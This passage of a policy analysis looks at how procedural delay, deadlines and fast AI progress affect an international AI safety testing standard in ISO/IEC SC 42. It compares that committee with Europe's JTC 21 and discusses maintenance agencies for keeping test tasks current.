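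Answering comments takes time too, and the rules set no limit on how many a country may submit. If SAC sent 300 comments on a committee draft, the working group would need 25 hours to spend five minutes on each, or about a dozen two-hour calls. A well-staffed country can write 300 comments more easily than a small working group can answer them. But careful reviewers also send long lists, and a test deserves careful review if its certificate could affect the release of valuable products.

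Members can delay a standard longest, and most politely, at the preliminary stage. A delegate could truthfully say that the science of testing models is immature and that SC 42 should study it before starting a standard. The rules list emerging technologies as a proper use of this stage. If the committee took the full 24 months, and the project then ran for 36 months with a one-year extension, members would wait more than six years for a final draft to vote on.

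There is no public evidence that China has used any of these moves in SC 42. But it has submitted objections to IEEE's Wi-Fi standards for years, which shows that it is willing to keep commenting on texts it can't stop.

### How delay becomes a block

Projects must reach the final-draft stage within 36 months, and headquarters also cancels any that haven't reached the enquiry stage by month 30. A project that reached enquiry at the last moment would risk missing the 36-month limit, because the 12-week enquiry vote and the 16 weeks allowed for preparing the final text add up to 28 weeks, and only about 26 would remain.

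If the secretariat and headquarters used all their allotted time, BSI's experts would have a little under two years to write and agree on the test. Only an International Standard can get the 12-month extension, so SAC's guidance on generative AI risks, a Technical Specification, must reach its final stage by about autumn 2027. ISO/IEC registered a guide to implementing 42001 on 11 March 2025, and ISO still listed it at the same stage in June 2026. The guide has until September 2027 to reach the enquiry stage and March 2028 to reach the final draft.

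SC 42's past projects show how little time the rules allow. Under today's rules, ISO/IEC 42001 would have been 27 days over the limit on the date of its final draft. The full extension would have left it about 11 months, enough for one more 36-week round of argument, but a second would have ended the project. ISO/IEC 23894 would also have needed an extension, because its enquiry draft came more than six weeks after month 30.

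Opponents kept the NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers from an enquiry ballot for about three and a half years. Today headquarters would cancel such a project after 30 months, or after about 42 if the extension moves both dates. Under that rule, the opponents might have stopped the ciphers just by prolonging the argument, without convincing a third of the members that the ciphers were unsafe.

Committees, as well as headquarters, can cancel projects. ISO/IEC expect committees to check at every meeting whether their projects are still relevant to the market. If a project is likely to finish so late that companies will adopt an alternative, the committee must cancel it or turn it into another kind of document. A country that had helped cause the delay could then cite it as a reason to cancel the project. SC 42 must also cancel a project that has missed its target dates and no longer has the support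 a new project would need. BSI would face this risk if laboratories grew tired of the work and fewer than five countries still supplied experts.

A deadline helps the side that is happy with no standard. BSI might refuse to replace "shall" with "should" in its draft at month ten, but accept the change at month 28 to reach the enquiry vote in time. An opponent could use delay mainly to weaken the text.

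BSI would have some defences against the time limit. Time that laboratories spend trying out a method on one another's systems doesn't count towards it. This could help a good deal, because several institutes would need to run the intrusion test on the same model before anyone could trust the scores. The management board can also order the secretariat to submit the latest draft for publication as a Technical Specification. If the project lapsed, BSI could propose the test again, but it would have to win another ballot.

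SC 42's committee manager has to request any extension or pause. The manager comes from ANSI, the American standards body, but shouldn't withhold a request for national reasons. Still, if China tried to delay a safety standard past its deadline, an American official would have to request any extra time.

### Europe is late without China

The European AI committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, offers a useful comparison, because only European national bodies vote there and China has no vote.

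The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. JTC 21 missed the deadline. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures, including small groups to finish the most delayed drafts and permission to publish a standard after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual final vote. They aimed to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. That would be about three and a half years after the Commission's request, about as long as 42001 took.

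The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, but companies complained that they couldn't prepare without the delayed standards. Partly for that reason, the Commission proposed postponing the rules, and the EU has since done so.

Europe took a long time even to adopt finished texts. According to iTeh Standards, JTC 21 published the European version of the risk guidance in February 2024, a year after the international one. The delay was longer for 42001. DIN's *Information technology* gives November 2025 as the start of the German project to adopt it, 23 months after ISO and IEC published the standard. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian edition, followed in May 2026. Most of the delay therefore came before the adoption project started, and the adoption itself took about six months.

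The comparison is imperfect because JTC 21 has a harder job than SC 42, since its standards must also satisfy the Commission, and because China isn't completely absent from its work. The two committees are developing two documents on language processing in parallel, and SAC voted in the process that produced the texts Europe adopts from SC 42. Still, the European experience makes it hard to believe that SC 42 would become fast if China left. It doesn't show how much time China would add to a text that Beijing strongly disliked.

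BSI remains a member of the European organisations despite Brexit, so it could propose the intrusion test there and avoid a Chinese vote. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said in Shanghai in July that AI standards were moving towards measurable quality and testing methods, according to CEN-CENELEC. But JTC 21 is already behind schedule, and developers in Hangzhou or San Francisco would have less reason to follow a European standard than an international one.

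### Models change faster than drafts

ISO/IEC sent out the enquiry draft of 42001 on 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. British commenters had until 2 January 2023 to work out what the chatbot might mean for a text that experts had been writing for more than two years. The experts could still make technical changes until autumn 2023, but the structure was already settled.

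The standard held up well after the shock, and Europe adopted the 2023 text without changes this year. According to its introduction, it "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and its instructions to assess risks and keep records apply to almost any technology. SC 42's terminology standard, which dates from 2022, became outdated sooner. By September 2024 the committee was already amending it to add generative AI terms.

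BSI's test would be much more likely to go out of date before it was published. Suppose BSI had proposed it in January 2025, won the ballot that April, and then progressed at the speed of 42001. The enquiry draft would go out around June 2027 and the standard would appear in August 2028. In 2025, while the experts would have been writing the test, leading developers concentrated on models that reason at length before they answer, and on agents that use software tools. By spring 2026, Anthropic had announced Mythos, which can exploit unknown software flaws. If the 50 tasks used flaws that were already public, such a model might well complete them all. The test would then no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a very dangerous one, and it would still be more than two years from publication.

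In this example, the tasks would be out of date by 2026 even if no one tried to delay the standard. If SAC added another round of drafts, the standard would slip into 2029.

Some parts of a safety standard become outdated faster than others. The test tasks probably become outdated first, because models improve and developers may train on any tasks that become public. A pass mark has to be replaced when its tasks are. Instructions for getting the best performance out of a model also become outdated quickly. A tester who learned to write good prompts in 2024 might badly underestimate a model in 2026 by giving it no tools and too little time.

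Other parts can last for years. A developer should still have people who didn't build the model test it before release, record which tools the testers gave it, and name someone with the power to stop the release. A duty to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days doesn't depend on how the model works. These rules would have made sense in 2023 and will probably still make sense in 2030.

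Fast change in AI weakens standards even when nobody intends it. In September 2024, SC 42 planned its red-teaming document as "exploratory testing of LLMs", but the scope has since become guidance that is not tied to any one technology. The document is now more likely to be useful when it comes out, but less specific about what a tester of the most capable models must do.

### Keeping the fast-changing parts up to date

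ISO and IEC have several ways to update a published standard, but most are slow. SC 42 must review a first edition within five years and may do so sooner. Amendments go through the same drafting and voting stages as a new text, and after two of them the committee must prepare a new edition. Corrections are quicker, but SC 42 may use them only to fix mistakes, not to replace outdated information. The committee can, however, start on a second edition once the first has reached the enquiry stage.

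When a document needs frequent changes, the management board can appoint a *maintenance agency*, a small body that keeps part of the content up to date. ISO and IEC can also publish standards as databases under separate procedures. BSI could put the durable rules into an International Standard and leave the tasks and pass marks to a maintenance agency. Updating them might then take weeks instead of years, if the management board agreed to delegate that much authority.

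The agency's membership would become very important. The board appoints the members on a proposal from the technical committee, and SC 42's secretariat, ANSI, would normally run the agency. China could reasonably object to an American-run body deciding which results show that a Chinese model is dangerous, and might ask for a seat in return for supporting the standard. Granting the seat could be worthwhile, since Chinese developers would have more reason to trust the results. But BSI would want the agency's rules to keep any one member from holding up a new set of tasks, because a list two or three years old would let dangerous models pass.
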